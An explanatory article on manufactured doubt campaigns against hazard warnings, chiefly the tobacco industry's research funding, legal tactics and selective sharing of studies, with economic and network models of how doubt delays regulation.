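# Manufactured doubt campaigns against scientists who warned of hazards

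## What manufactured doubt is and how the four hazard disputes ran

Manufactured doubt is an organised effort to delay action by making a scientific finding, or the people who report it, look less reliable than the evidence warrants. Historians and public health researchers use the term mainly for campaigns by companies whose products turned out to be hazardous. The best-known case is the American tobacco industry's response to the finding that smoking causes lung cancer. Disputes over acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change followed a similar pattern. In the 2020s, some researchers who warn that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do serious harm have accused companies and their allies of starting such a campaign against them. Critics answer that the warnings themselves come from a funded campaign.

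"Doubt is our product," an executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 document, in the phrase that writers on the subject quote most often. The executive called doubt the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. According to SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, the document was a plan to put defensive editorial text into cigarette advertisements.

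### The definition and its borders

Goldberg and Vandenberg (2021) compared five campaigns in *The science of spin* and gave a working definition of manufactured doubt as the deliberate alteration and misrepresentation of knowable facts to promote an agenda, often for money. This definition is slightly too narrow, because some of the most useful statements in these disputes did not alter any facts.

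Vinyl chloride, the raw material of PVC plastic, is a good example. In early 1974 a company doctor in Louisville, Kentucky, reported four cases of a very rare liver cancer among workers at one plant, and the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, proposed to allow no detectable exposure. According to Michaels and Monforton's *Manufacturing Uncertainty* (2005), the plastics trade association then hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, which advised it to propose a looser limit and to say that nobody had demonstrated a health hazard at that level. In its internal papers the firm reminded the client that nobody had demonstrated the level to be safe either, which was also true but was left out of the campaign line. Michaels and Monforton write as advocates of regulation, and their project got its main funding from a trust that a court set up in the breast implant litigation, but they quote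 the firm's own words.

Manufactured doubt is harder to expose than a lie about a fact. In the vinyl chloride dispute, manufacturers also concealed from regulators that laboratory animals were developing the same cancer at exposures below the legal limit. But the public relations line contained no false statements.

In ordinary lobbying, a company can accept the science and openly argue that a rule costs too much or restricts people's freedom. Voters and officials can weigh that argument. But people seldom believe a company facing regulation about whether its own product is dangerous. In the economics paper *Merchants of Doubt*, Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon (2016) start from this problem and argue that the company may therefore turn to covert tactics, such as damaging the credibility of whoever reports the danger.

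Scientific disagreement is harder to separate from manufactured doubt, since the two can use identical sentences. *Social Studies of Science and denialism* (de Camargo, 2026) follows legal scholars in distinguishing them by purpose. Honest critics try to settle the question, while a campaign tries to prolong the appearance of dissent. A contrarian, someone who publicly rejects a finding most specialists accept, may therefore have no part in any campaign. Purpose is difficult to prove from outside, and the strongest cases rest on internal documents that lawsuits forced into the open.

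### Why doubt costs less than proof

Regulators never have complete evidence. Researchers may not feed people a suspected poison to see what dose causes cancer, so the evidence for a hazard comes from animal experiments and from comparisons of people who happened to be exposed with people who were not. Each study has flaws that a critic can easily list.

In 1980, the US Centers for Disease Control alerted doctors after four studies had linked aspirin to Reye's syndrome in children with flu or chicken pox. The country recorded 555 cases that year, and about a third of the children who developed the illness died. As Michaels and Monforton recount, the aspirin industry named 17 flaws in the studies and asked for better ones. With help from the White House budget office, the industry delayed mandatory warning labels until 1986. Cases later fell to a handful a year.

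The evidence needed to answer a doubt can take decades to appear. In the 1960s the Upjohn company switched a Connecticut plant from benzidine, a known cause of bladder cancer, to a related chemical, dichlorobenzidine. When OSHA proposed to regulate dichlorobenzidine in 1973, Upjohn replied that benzidine had probably caused the cancers seen at the plant. No one could have disproved this then, because the workers had not handled the new chemical long enough for a rise in tumours to show. A 1995 study found an eightfold excess of bladder cancer among workers hired after the plant stopped using benzidine.

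Such replies get their force from the standard of proof, which is how much evidence people demand before they accept a hazard as real or act on it. *Scientific Certainty Argumentation Methods (SCAMs)* (2008) argues that science can show a claim to be false but cannot finally prove one. Opponents who persuade an agency to wait for proof can therefore postpone most rules, often for decades, while the product stays on sale. Michaels and Monforton also fault environmental activists who demand certainty that a new technology will do no harm, a standard that no technology could meet.

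Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon model the official's decision with a formula. If the true severity of a harm is *s* and the official sets a rule of strictness *x*, the official's loss is (*x* − *s*)² + *F*, where *F* is the fixed cost of making any rule. The loss from doing nothing is *s*². An official who knows *s* acts only if *s*² is larger than *F*, and one who is unsure acts only if the square of the *expected* severity is larger than *F*. Suppose the severity is either 2 or 10 and *F* is 50. An official who thinks the worse case 65 per cent likely expects a severity of 7.2, whose square is about 52, and acts. At 60 per cent, the expected severity is 6.8, whose square is about 46, and the official does not act. Lowering the official's estimate by those five percentage points is therefore enough to prevent a rule, without showing that the product is safe.

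Bramoullé and Orset (2015), in *Manufacturing Doubt*, model the public instead. In their model, the government follows public opinion, and citizens give a reassuring industry report the same weight as an independent experiment. If scientists put the probability of harm at *p* and industry issues *m* reports, citizens put it at *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*λ*^*m*), where *λ* measures how reliable people think one experiment is. For experiments that give the right answer two times in three, *λ* is 2, and each report halves the odds that the public assigns to harm. Three reports then lower the public's belief from 90 per cent to 53 per cent. If scientists are 99 per cent sure, industry needs seven reports to get the public below half. Industry therefore spends more as scientists grow more certain, until overcoming their certainty would cost more than lax regulation is worth, at which point it abruptly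 stops spending.

The two economists note that this fits the long lags between scientific agreement and serious policy, and the sudden reversals in the public statements of tobacco and energy interests. The fit is only suggestive. The model depends almost entirely on citizens being unable to tell the two kinds of report apart, which is most plausible when the sponsor stays hidden.

### Who takes part

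Companies supply the money and often the data, since agencies depend on regulated firms for much of the science they use. Trade associations pool the cost and let firms avoid speaking alone. Public relations firms choose the message and carry methods from one industry to the next. Hill & Knowlton worked for the chemical manufacturers from 1951, when Congress was investigating additives in food. It then designed the cigarette companies' campaign, which included the industry's own research bodies. In 1967 it advised the asbestos producer Johns-Manville to help set up an Asbestos Information Association, and one of the firm's executives became the association's first full-time head.

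Some of these bodies are front groups, organisations that present themselves as independent while serving an undisclosed sponsor. Think tanks are private institutes that produce policy arguments, often with money from donors who have a stake in them. They contribute reports and access to officials. Contrarian scientists lend their credentials. Journalists provide the audience, and Teagarden, in a 2018 review of *Merchants of Doubt*, describes their habit of giving each side equal time as one of the campaigns' main assets. Legislators can change the rules of evidence. In 2000 Congress passed the Data Quality Act, two paragraphs in a 712-page spending law, without hearings or debate. The act created a procedure for formally challenging information that federal agencies publish.

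Some of these people don't know they are part of a campaign. Goldberg and Vandenberg distinguish the manufacturers of doubt, who shape the message, from its perpetuators, who pass it on and may sincerely believe it. Most journalists and many officials are perpetuators. Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore (2021), in *The Science for Profit Model*, reviewed 68 publications and found the same five broad strategies in eight sectors, from gambling to pharmaceuticals, so the division of labour is not unique to tobacco.

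### The four disputes and their delays

| Dispute | First warning | Specialists largely agree | Main regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and cancer | 1912, a suggestion by Isaac Adler; 1950, the first strong studies | 1954 to 1964 | 1965, US warning labels; 1971, end of US broadcast advertising; 2009, federal control of tobacco products |
| Acid rain | Late 1960s, Svante Odén in Sweden; 1972, first reports from North America | Early 1980s | 1990, US limits on sulphur dioxide from power plants |
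| Ozone layer | 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) | 1976 for the basic chemistry; 1988 for the Antarctic hole | 1978, US ban on most CFC sprays; 1987, Montreal Protocol |
| Climate change | 1896, Svante Arrhenius's calculation; 1965, a report to the US president | 1979 that warming would come; 1995 that a human influence was already visible | 1992, UN framework convention; 1997, Kyoto Protocol; 2015, Paris Agreement |

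Each date involves a judgement, which affects how long the delay looks. For smoking, *Maintaining momentum*, a history of lung cancer in the United States, credits Adler with the first formal suggestion of a link and treats the 1950 study by Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill as a landmark. *Molecular mechanisms of the preventable causes of cancer in the United States* puts scientific acceptance at 1954. The official American finding came ten years later. According to the CDC's *A History of the Surgeon General's Reports on Smoking and Health*, the surgeon general's advisory committee named smoking as a cause of lung cancer in men and a probable cause in women. The delay is one year if measured from that report to the first labelling law, but fifty-five years if measured from 1954 to 2009.

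Campaigns cannot fully explain any of these gaps. According to polling figures in the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*, 44 per cent of Americans believed in 1958 that smoking caused cancer, and 78 per cent believed it by 1968. The figure might have risen sooner without the industry's efforts. But most of the public had accepted the finding about forty years before federal control of tobacco products began, so something other than disbelief was delaying that control. De Camargo notes that by the late 1970s the industry itself had moved on to arguing for smokers' freedom.

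Regulatory procedure also takes time. A US agency has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and answer the substantive ones, and for expensive rules it must also show that the benefits exceed the costs. Acid rain and climate change added disputes between the places that emitted the pollution and those it harmed, and cutting emissions meant changing how power plants ran. CFCs were easier to regulate because there were few producers and substitutes were within reach. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol thirteen years after the first warning, despite industry opposition and before specialists had determined what was causing the Antarctic ozone hole.

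### The thesis of "Merchants of Doubt"

In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Oreskes and Conway argue that the four disputes resemble one another because some of the same people took part in them. A small group of physicists with good political connections, working with industry and free-market institutes, disputed one finding after another. The group included Frederick Seitz, Fred Singer and William Nierenberg. Seitz, a solid-state physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, later directed a biomedical research programme for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds. Singer, a physicist who had worked on rockets and satellites, disputed the science of acid rain and ozone depletion and wrote against tobacco regulation. Oreskes and Conway say that Nierenberg, a nuclear physicist, worked behind the scenes to soften government reports on climate and acid rain in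 1983 and 1984.

Seitz and Nierenberg founded the George C. Marshall Institute in 1984 with the astrophysicist Robert Jastrow. It first supported President Reagan's missile defence programme, then turned to environmental questions after the Soviet Union collapsed. In the Los Angeles Times' *Seeds of doubt against climate science*, Oreskes and Conway trace the men's motive mainly to the Cold War and say the men saw environmental regulation as creeping government control. On this account, the physicists acted from conviction, although others paid for much of the campaigning around them.

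The evidence on tumours has nothing to do with the evidence on stratospheric chlorine, so a person who finds both inadequate, without doing original research on either, is probably reacting to the fact that both findings invite regulation. But someone who sincerely wanted a very high standard of proof before any new rule would also appear in all four disputes. The recurring names therefore show shared politics but not bad faith, which has to be established from documents and conduct.

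The sociologist Reiner Grundmann raised a different objection in a 2013 review, arguing that the book assumed policy follows once people understand the science, and so blamed the contrarians for too much of the inaction. The polling on smoking gives his view some support. The book's main figures are also only one of the links between the disputes. Hill & Knowlton was moving between industries three decades before the Marshall Institute existed.

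### Evidence, assessment, person

A campaign can attack the evidence itself, as the aspirin makers did when they alleged 17 flaws in the studies. This is slow because new studies keep appearing and the campaign has to answer each one.

A doubt campaign can instead target an official assessment, which sums up many studies for people who will never read them and is written by a government body or expert panel. One successful challenge to an assessment can have the effect of many challenges to individual studies. In 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency received a petition to stop distributing a 1986 booklet that warned car mechanics about asbestos in brakes. The agency took the booklet off its website and promised a revised version, which had not appeared more than a year later.

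The remaining target is the scientist personally. Goldberg and Vandenberg describe personal attacks by the pesticide maker Syngenta on a scientist who found that its weedkiller atrazine disrupted the hormones of aquatic animals. Such an attack needs no scientific content. In Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon's model, if an official comes to believe that a witness would sound the alarm regardless of the facts, the official learns nothing from the alarm, even when it is true.

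## Paying for research to keep a question open: tobacco

At the start of the cigarette companies' first joint campaign, the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton advised them to take control of the research on smoking. In the winter of 1953–54 the firm's head, John W. Hill, had considered personal attacks on researchers and dismissed them as shortsighted, according to the historian Allan Brandt in *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century*. Hill also dismissed blanket assurances that cigarettes were safe.

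### The plan of December 1953

By late 1953 the evidence against cigarettes came from studies comparing lung cancer patients with other people, and from experiments in which tobacco tar gave mice tumours. In mid-December the heads of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* dates the meeting to 14 December, and PBS's *A Council of War* to the 15th. In a memo of 24 December the firm called its clients' trouble "a serious problem of public relations".

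Hill had given up smoking for health reasons about ten years earlier. The advice to the companies relied on scientists' reputation for having no stake in the answer. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Hill & Knowlton*, the plan was for the industry to create and publicise a major scientific controversy, because a denial would look self-interested and a demand for more science would not. Hill's staff began looking for scientists who already doubted the link, especially those who had proposed another cause for the cancers.

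Funding research also protected the companies better than denial. One good study can refute a company that calls its product harmless, but a company that says it is paying to find out can welcome the same study as a contribution to an unfinished inquiry. In Bramoullé and Orset's model, industry has to keep issuing reassuring reports to keep public concern low. Hill's plan needed fewer of them because the existence of a research committee suggested that scientists had not settled the matter.

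The companies announced the committee on 4 January 1954 in "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement in 448 newspapers that reached an estimated 43 million Americans. They attributed their main claims to unnamed "distinguished authorities", including the claim that "there is no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer. Of their own view, they said only that they believed their products were "not injurious to health". They promised to fund research "into all phases of tobacco use and health", under a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity" and a board with no interest in the industry.

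Parts of this were defensible in 1954. Specialists had not yet reached a consensus, and according to Edwin Jacobs, an industry lawyer, many executives expected later research to clear cigarettes. But some of the authorities the companies relied on had said only that the question needed more work, and had conceded that the suspicion might have merit. It is easier to check whether the companies kept their promises about research than what their executives believed.

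### Grants that avoided the question

The first chairman of the committee's scientific advisory board was Clarence Cook Little, a geneticist. In a 1955 television interview, the broadcaster Edward R. Murrow asked him what would happen if researchers found a cancer-causing agent in cigarettes, and Little replied that the committee would make it public immediately. Five years later, he testified in a lawsuit that the committee had not studied tobacco smoke because nobody had proved it carcinogenic. Little had also refused to fund animal experiments, arguing that they were relevant only to animals, and the committee had sponsored no epidemiology, the study of disease in populations. The committee therefore had almost no way to find out whether cigarettes contained a cancer-causing agent, as it had promised to do.

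The companies could do all this without anyone faking a result. They chose the advisory board, and no one known to favour the cigarette explanation sat on the original one. Board members and their institutions also received grants. The board nevertheless included well-respected researchers, and much of the work was sound basic biology. In a 1989 survey of scientists with grants, only one in six said their research had anything to do with smoking and health. The great majority believed that smoking caused serious disease, but the committee could still use their reputations.

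People inside the industry described the programme in similar terms. Tobacco Tactics quotes lawyers at Covington & Burling, a firm that represented several tobacco companies, who wrote in 1963 that most of the research was "diffuse" and not designed to test the case against cigarettes. Philip Morris's research director was blunter in 1970: "We are interested in evidence which we believe denies the allegation" that smoking causes disease. The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke* records that the committee took the name Council for Tobacco Research in 1964, after the surgeon general's report.

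### What the lawyers controlled

From 1966 industry lawyers made many of the council's funding decisions. Lisa Bero reports in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* that the council spent at least $14.6 million on "special projects" between 1972 and 1991. Lawyers helped to select and design these projects and disseminate the results. Law firms also paid directly for studies, including work on genetic factors in lung disease and on the effects of stress and low-protein diets. Defence lawyers could present any of these factors to a jury as a possible alternative cause of disease.

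In April 1978, Ernest Pepples, the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, described the council's uses in a memo to the company's chairman. Pepples wrote that it had begun as public relations and also fulfilled a legal responsibility. The special projects were also meant to find scientists and doctors who might testify for the industry in lawsuits or before legislators.

Lawyers also controlled what outsiders could find out. American courts usually let a company withhold communications with its lawyers, so research that passed through a law firm was harder for a plaintiff to obtain. Brown & Williamson's lawyers screened scientific reports from affiliated companies for this reason. In 1986, contrary to the aims of the Frank Statement, one of them, J. K. Wells, advised that British American Tobacco, the parent company, should "cease producing information in Canada, Germany, Brazil and other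 places" that would help plaintiffs.

### Private knowledge and public statements

| Inside the companies | In public |
|---|---|
| 1953: Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, surveys 78 papers and concludes that clinical studies tend to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer | 1954: the companies advertise that there is "no proof" |
| 1958: a British American Tobacco scientist consults experts in the United States and Canada and reports that all but one believe smoking causes lung cancer | 1957: a Philip Morris executive tells tobacco traders that there is "not one shred of conclusive evidence" |
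| 1961: a Liggett & Myers memorandum lists cancer-causing and cancer-promoting materials in cigarette tobacco | 1963: Reynolds writes to a schoolteacher that medical science has established no direct causal link with any disease |
| 1962: Alan Rodgman, another Reynolds chemist, calls the evidence against cigarettes "overwhelming" and the evidence on the other side "scant" | 1968: the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, publishes a pamphlet denying that scientific proof exists |
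| 1978: a Lorillard scientist writes that smoking "can never be safe" | 1978: Philip Morris publishes the statement that cigarettes "have never been proven unsafe" |

A chemist's opinion is not necessarily the company's, and Teague described the animal evidence of 1953 as inconclusive. The gap between what the chemists wrote and what the company said publicly is harder to excuse after 1964. Rodgman also wrote in his 1962 report that Reynolds had left much of its data on smoke unpublished because the data concerned cancer-causing compounds or material the company might patent.

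The 1969 Brown & Williamson document with the line "Doubt is our product" is weaker evidence that the company privately knew smoking causes disease than its fame suggests. It came from the marketing side, and SourceWatch can only guess who wrote it. A companion paper gives the project's first objective as removing from millions of minds "the false conviction" that smoking causes disease, and whoever wrote that may have believed the conviction was false. The proposal does show that marketing staff saw controversy as something they could produce and market to compete with the evidence. The company later tested advertisements of this kind for its Kool brand on focus groups.

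In a 1972 memo, Fred Panzer, a vice president of the Tobacco Institute, described the industry's strategy over nearly twenty years as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". He thought this had worked in court and in politics but was failing with the public, who needed another explanation to believe in. He proposed two: that smokers differ in constitution from non-smokers, and that many factors contribute to the diseases blamed on smoking. The industry funded research on both.

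### The 2006 judgment

The US government sued the companies in 1999. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, the federal judge Gladys Kessler (2006) found that they had devised and carried out a scheme to defraud consumers in most, but not all, of the areas the government alleged. She found that in the 1950s they had begun a joint campaign to deny and distort a link between smoking and disease that they recognised in their internal documents. She called the research committee "a sophisticated public relations vehicle".

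The companies were liable under a civil provision of the racketeering law, so nobody went to prison. The *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia required corrective statements on five subjects, including the health effects of smoking and of secondhand smoke. It also barred the companies from recreating the Council for Tobacco Research in form or function, and required them to keep their litigation documents on public websites until September 2016.

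The penalties were light compared with the findings. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*, Kessler regretted that an earlier appeals ruling prevented stronger measures. Philip Morris replied that neither the law nor the evidence supported the decision. In 2009 an appeals court upheld part of Kessler's ruling and set part of it aside. *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*, published by the American Lung Association, which was a party to the case, reports that the corrective advertisements finally ran in 2017 and 2018.

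### Passive smoking and the Japanese studies

The industry's argument for smokers' freedom is much weaker if the smoke harms other people. In 1978 the Roper polling organisation advised the Tobacco Institute that the long-run answer on passive smoking was to develop and publicise credible medical evidence that it did no harm.

Evidence soon linked secondhand smoke to lung cancer. In 1981 the Japanese epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama reported on a large group of married women who did not smoke. Wives of heavy smokers had up to twice the lung cancer risk of wives of non-smokers, and the risk rose with how much the husband smoked.

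Industry representatives raised a reasonable objection called misclassification bias. Some people who say they have never smoked are lying or have forgotten. Since smokers tend to marry smokers, these hidden smokers will be more common among smokers' wives, and their cancers will make the husbands' smoke look dangerous. Suppose that smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by ten, and that 5 per cent of the supposedly non-smoking wives of smokers really smoke, against 2 per cent of the wives of non-smokers. The average risk is then 1.45 times that of a true non-smoker for smokers' wives and 1.18 times for non-smokers' wives. Smokers' wives would therefore have 23 per cent more lung cancer than non-smokers' wives even if passive smoking had no effect. For hidden smoking alone to double the rate, about 15 per cent of smokers' wives would have to be hidden smokers. It was therefore worth measuring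 how many Japanese women concealed their smoking.

The companies arranged for a study to measure it and hid their role. *How the tobacco industry responded to an influential study* (Hong and Bero, 2002) reconstructs the project from internal documents. Two Japanese scientists, Eiji Yano and Jun Kagawa, were the named investigators. A Philip Morris memo proposed Chris Proctor, the chief scientist at British American Tobacco, as "behind-the-scenes" director, and predicted that the data would very probably contradict Hirayama's defenders. Covington & Burling received $30,000 to manage the project. Company officials discussed passing the money through the Center for Indoor Air Research, which the industry had created in 1988, to "hide" their involvement, but several companies eventually paid directly.

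The first draft of the paper named only the two Japanese scientists as authors. The second added Peter Lee, a British statistician who consulted for the industry, and from the third draft on, Lee was the sole author. In the version published in 1995, Lee reported urine tests on 400 married women. By Hong and Bero's account, the tests contradicted 22 of the 106 women who said they had never smoked, and the paper concluded that studies like Hirayama's had "little scientific basis".

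A tobacco company spokesman later defended the paper to HealthDay, a health news service, saying that it clearly stated its industry funding. The paper acknowledged support from "several companies of the tobacco industry", but that acknowledgment did not disclose that a company scientist had supervised the work and a law firm had managed it. Yano, who had kept the original data, reported in 2005 that Lee's analysis left out results that did not support misclassification, and that the full data led to a different conclusion.

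Bero and a colleague, Deborah Barnes, collected 106 review articles on passive smoking to test how closely their conclusions followed their authors' affiliations, and scored each article for quality. The odds that a review would find passive smoking harmless were about 88 times as high if its author had ties to the tobacco industry, though the estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 16 to 477. The quality scores had no detectable relation to the conclusions, so a policymaker who checked only the methods would have missed the pattern. Some of the effect may come from companies hiring people who already doubted the hazard.

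### "Sound science" and the rule of two

Besides answering individual studies, Philip Morris sought rules that would raise the standard of proof officials applied to all studies. It presented this effort as a defence of "sound science".

Philip Morris hired public relations firms to help form The Advancement for Sound Science Coalition, a front group made to look like a grassroots body of scientists and policymakers (University of California, San Francisco, 2001). In Europe, the company promoted a code of "Good Epidemiology Practices" that the Chemical Manufacturers Association had first proposed. Much of such a code is uncontroversial, but Philip Morris's version included a requirement that officials disregard any relative risk below 2.

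A relative risk is the rate of disease among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people. A value of 1 means the rates are equal, and 2 means the rate is twice as high among exposed people. Caution about values under 2 is legitimate for two reasons. First, small errors can produce them, as the example of the hidden smokers shows. Second, if the relative risk is *R*, the share of exposed patients whose illness was caused by the exposure is (*R* − 1) / *R*, which exceeds one half only when *R* exceeds 2. Below that point, a court could not conclude from the statistics alone that exposure probably caused a particular person's cancer.

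A regulator has to ask how many people will fall ill, which depends on how common the disease and the exposure are. In 1998 the International Agency for Research on Cancer published a European study that put the relative risk of lung cancer at 1.16, a 16 per cent increase, for non-smokers married to smokers and 1.17 for those exposed at work. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 unexposed people get lung cancer each year and that 20 million people live with a smoker. A relative risk of 1.16 would then mean 320 extra cases a year. Under the rule of two, officials would have to ignore those cases, but they could still act on a chemical that tripled an annual one-in-a-million risk for 10,000 workers, which would cause one extra case in fifty years.

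If the true risk was 1.16, no further research could have satisfied the rule. A larger study with better measurements and urine tests for every participant would only have estimated the number more precisely, and officials would still have rejected it as too small. Even Hirayama's result would barely have reached the threshold, and only for the wives of heavy smokers. The sensible response to a weak association is to test for errors that might have caused it and to look at other evidence, such as whether risk rises with dose and what the smoke contains.

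Philip Morris did not get the European Union to adopt the rule. British American Tobacco, which studied Philip Morris's campaign, pursued a related aim there. Legally required rules for assessing risk would "remove the possibility of introducing public smoking restrictions" based on risk claims, according to a 1995 company document that Smith, Gilmore and Fooks quote in a panel in Bero's chapter. The company recruited a Brussels think tank, the European Policy Centre, and firms from the oil, chemical and drug industries to lobby with it. In the United States, tobacco companies quietly helped to bring about the Data Quality Act and a 1998 law that let the public request the data behind federally funded studies. Neither law applied to data from industry-funded research.

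The main American target was the Environmental Protection Agency's assessment of passive smoking, published in December 1992, which classified secondhand smoke as a human carcinogen. Philip Morris called its plan to slow the assessment "sand in the gears", and Landman and Glantz (2009) write that Virginia congressman Thomas Bliley helped carry it out. They put the delay at two and a half years. Stanton Glantz was himself a target of the industry. Bero is more cautious, writing that the volume of industry comments "probably" delayed the release. Bero adds that some of the criticisms were valid and that the agency improved the report by answering them. The companies then challenged the assessment in court and won on procedural grounds in 1998, and its standing remained in doubt until 2002.

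### The sugar precedent and later tobacco research

American sugar producers paid for research that drew attention away from their product before the cigarette companies did. They set up the Sugar Research Foundation in 1943, eleven years before the Frank Statement, and the tobacco committee later hired the foundation's first scientific director. The aim of the foundation's dental research, according to its 1950 annual report, was to control tooth decay "by methods other than restricting carbohydrate intake" (quoted in Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt, 2015, *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*).

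Sugar producers could not plausibly deny that sugar damaged teeth, so they promoted remedies other than eating less of it. In the late 1960s the foundation helped pay for work on a vaccine against tooth decay and on an enzyme that might break up plaque. Its successor organisation then sent a report on research priorities to the National Institute of Dental Research, a federal agency planning a campaign to end tooth decay within a decade. Kearns and colleagues compared the texts line by line and found that the agency's 1971 call for research proposals included 78 per cent of the industry report. Research on which foods damage teeth most, which could have hurt sugar sales, was missing from the priorities.

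The study relies on a single collection of industry papers, and interviewing the people involved was not possible. Government scientists had also been interested in vaccines and enzymes before the sugar industry provided money. *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity*, a 2025 article, goes further and credits the sugar industry with inventing many of the methods that tobacco companies later used. The dates and the shared director make some borrowing likely. But Hill & Knowlton also brought experience from other industries, and the evidence does not establish how much of its plan came from the sugar industry.

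Tobacco companies still pay for a lot of research. Braun, Klingelhöfer and colleagues (2024), in *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, counted 166 papers with industry funding in 2009 and 413 in 2021. China's state tobacco company supported 37 per cent of all the papers they found. Most of the work was in fields such as chemistry and agriculture, and less than 2 per cent was in public health, so the rise alone is not a sign of manufactured doubt. Braun and colleagues also describe a more troubling case from 2020, when news outlets around the world reported that nicotine protected people against COVID-19. Later research disproved the claim, and the group behind the original papers had connections to the tobacco industry.

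Their data end in January 2022. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, published in 2025, warns governments against partnerships with tobacco companies, but it bases its account of the industry's motives on much older papers, including a 1989 planning document. It is far less certain how tobacco and nicotine companies are using research money in 2025 and 2026 than how they used it in 1954.

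## How selective evidence misleads honest readers

The tobacco companies paid for a great deal of research, but a sponsor can mislead people without paying for a single study. Some honest studies point the wrong way by chance, and a sponsor can pass those on. Sharing only the genuine results that favour one side is called selective sharing. In 1954 the cigarette companies' research committee sent a pamphlet that emphasised favourable findings to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) uses a computer model to examine how far selective sharing can move public belief away from what scientists have found.

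### The network model

The people in the model choose between two actions. Action A is familiar and succeeds half the time. Action B is less well understood, and its success rate is either 0.5 + *ε* or 0.5 − *ε*, where *ε* is the difference from A's rate. B is the better action, but nobody knows this at the start. In a dispute about a hazard, A could stand for leaving a product alone, B for restricting it, and a success for a person who stays healthy.

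Each of *K* scientists has a credence, the probability they give to B being better. In every round, the scientists whose credence is above 0.5 each try B *n* times, so *n* is the size of a study. They share the results with the colleagues they are connected to, and everyone updates by Bayes' rule. The rule multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by the probability of the new result if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of that result if it is false.

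Policymakers run no experiments. Each one starts out sceptical of B, hears directly from *k* of the scientists, and updates their beliefs by the same rule. A propagandist sees every study and sends the policymakers only those in which B succeeded less than half the time. Nobody invents or hides a result, and the propagandist does not influence the scientists.

In simulations by Weatherall and her colleagues, policymakers lagged only slightly behind the scientists when there was no propagandist. When there was one, the policymakers became nearly certain of the wrong answer across a wide range of settings, while the scientists agreed on the right one.

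### A worked example

Suppose B's true success rate is 0.6 and the rival hypothesis is that it is 0.4, so *ε* is 0.1. A study of 10 trials will show successes in fewer than half its trials about 17 per cent of the time, and a study of 100 trials less than 2 per cent of the time. If scientists divide 1,000 trials into 100 small studies, the propagandist can expect about 17 misleading ones to share. If they run 10 large studies instead, there is about a five in six chance that the propagandist will have nothing to share.

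A reader who is 90 per cent confident that the rate is 0.6, which is true, rather than 0.4 can be misled by three reports of 4 successes in 10. Each success is 1.5 times as probable under the true hypothesis as under the rival one, and the reverse holds for each failure. A report with two more failures than successes therefore divides the reader's odds by 1.5², or 2.25. Three reports divide them by about 11.4, so the odds fall from 9 to 1 to 0.79 to 1, and the reader's confidence falls to about 44 per cent.

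The reader has adjusted their beliefs correctly in response to three genuine results. Together, the 100 small studies would contain about 600 successes and 400 failures, and a reader who saw them all would have almost no doubt left.

### Who wins the tug of war

Weatherall and colleagues describe the outcome as a tug of war between the scientists and the propagandist. In the example, a ten-trial study has on average two more successes than failures. The propagandist can forward only one study in six, but those studies average 2.8 more failures than successes. On average, a policymaker will therefore move towards the truth only by hearing directly from more than about 24 per cent of the scientists. If the rates are 0.55 and 0.45 instead, the necessary share rises to about 79 per cent. With the original rates and studies of 100 trials, it is below 1 per cent.

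In the simulations, too, policymakers were easier to mislead when they listened to fewer scientists, when the two actions differed less, and when the studies were small. Medical research is vulnerable because human bodies vary so much that the data are often ambiguous.

More scientists did not necessarily help. If a policymaker has time to listen to only five people, extra researchers mostly give the propagandist more material. A long scientific debate can also harm the public. The philosopher Kevin Zollman had earlier found that scientists sometimes do better when results spread slowly, because a run of misleading data is less likely to make everyone abandon a good theory. But when the propagandist is winning, a slower consensus leaves more time to forward misleading studies.

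Weatherall and colleagues recommend funding a few large studies instead of many small ones. This works when the effect is reasonably large. If the two actions being compared barely differ, larger studies can favor the worse one more often than small studies do, because fewer of them end in a tie. A large misleading study is also more convincing than a small one.

A sponsor with its own laboratory can mislead readers most by running the smallest studies possible. In the extreme case, it could divide 1,000 trials of B into 1,000 studies of one trial each and publish only the 400 or so failures, so that B seems never to work. But research costs money, and readers may dismiss it once they learn who paid. Forwarding other people's studies costs little, and in the model it is often more effective, especially when many scientists are working on a difficult problem.

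Journalists can have a similar effect without meaning to. In another version of the model, a journalist reports one study for each side in every round. If each study has ten trials and the true success rate is 0.6, the two reported studies together have on average about one more success than failures, while two studies picked at random have four more. Policymakers who relied on the balanced journalist still moved towards the truth, but much more slowly.

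The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) describes philosophers' models of this kind as highly idealised. We cannot use this model to estimate how many years selective sharing added to the delay over tobacco. But it does show that a campaign using only genuine results could have misled people who reasoned well.

### Readers who know about the bias

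Most of the damage in the model occurs because the policymakers treat a forwarded report like any other. Suppose instead that the reader in the worked example knows the sender forwards only studies in which fewer than half the trials succeeded. Four successes in ten is then a surprisingly good result, because if the rate were 0.4, the sender would more often have had studies with two or three successes to forward. Once the reader allows for the selection, the same three reports *raise* belief in the true rate from 90 per cent to about 98.

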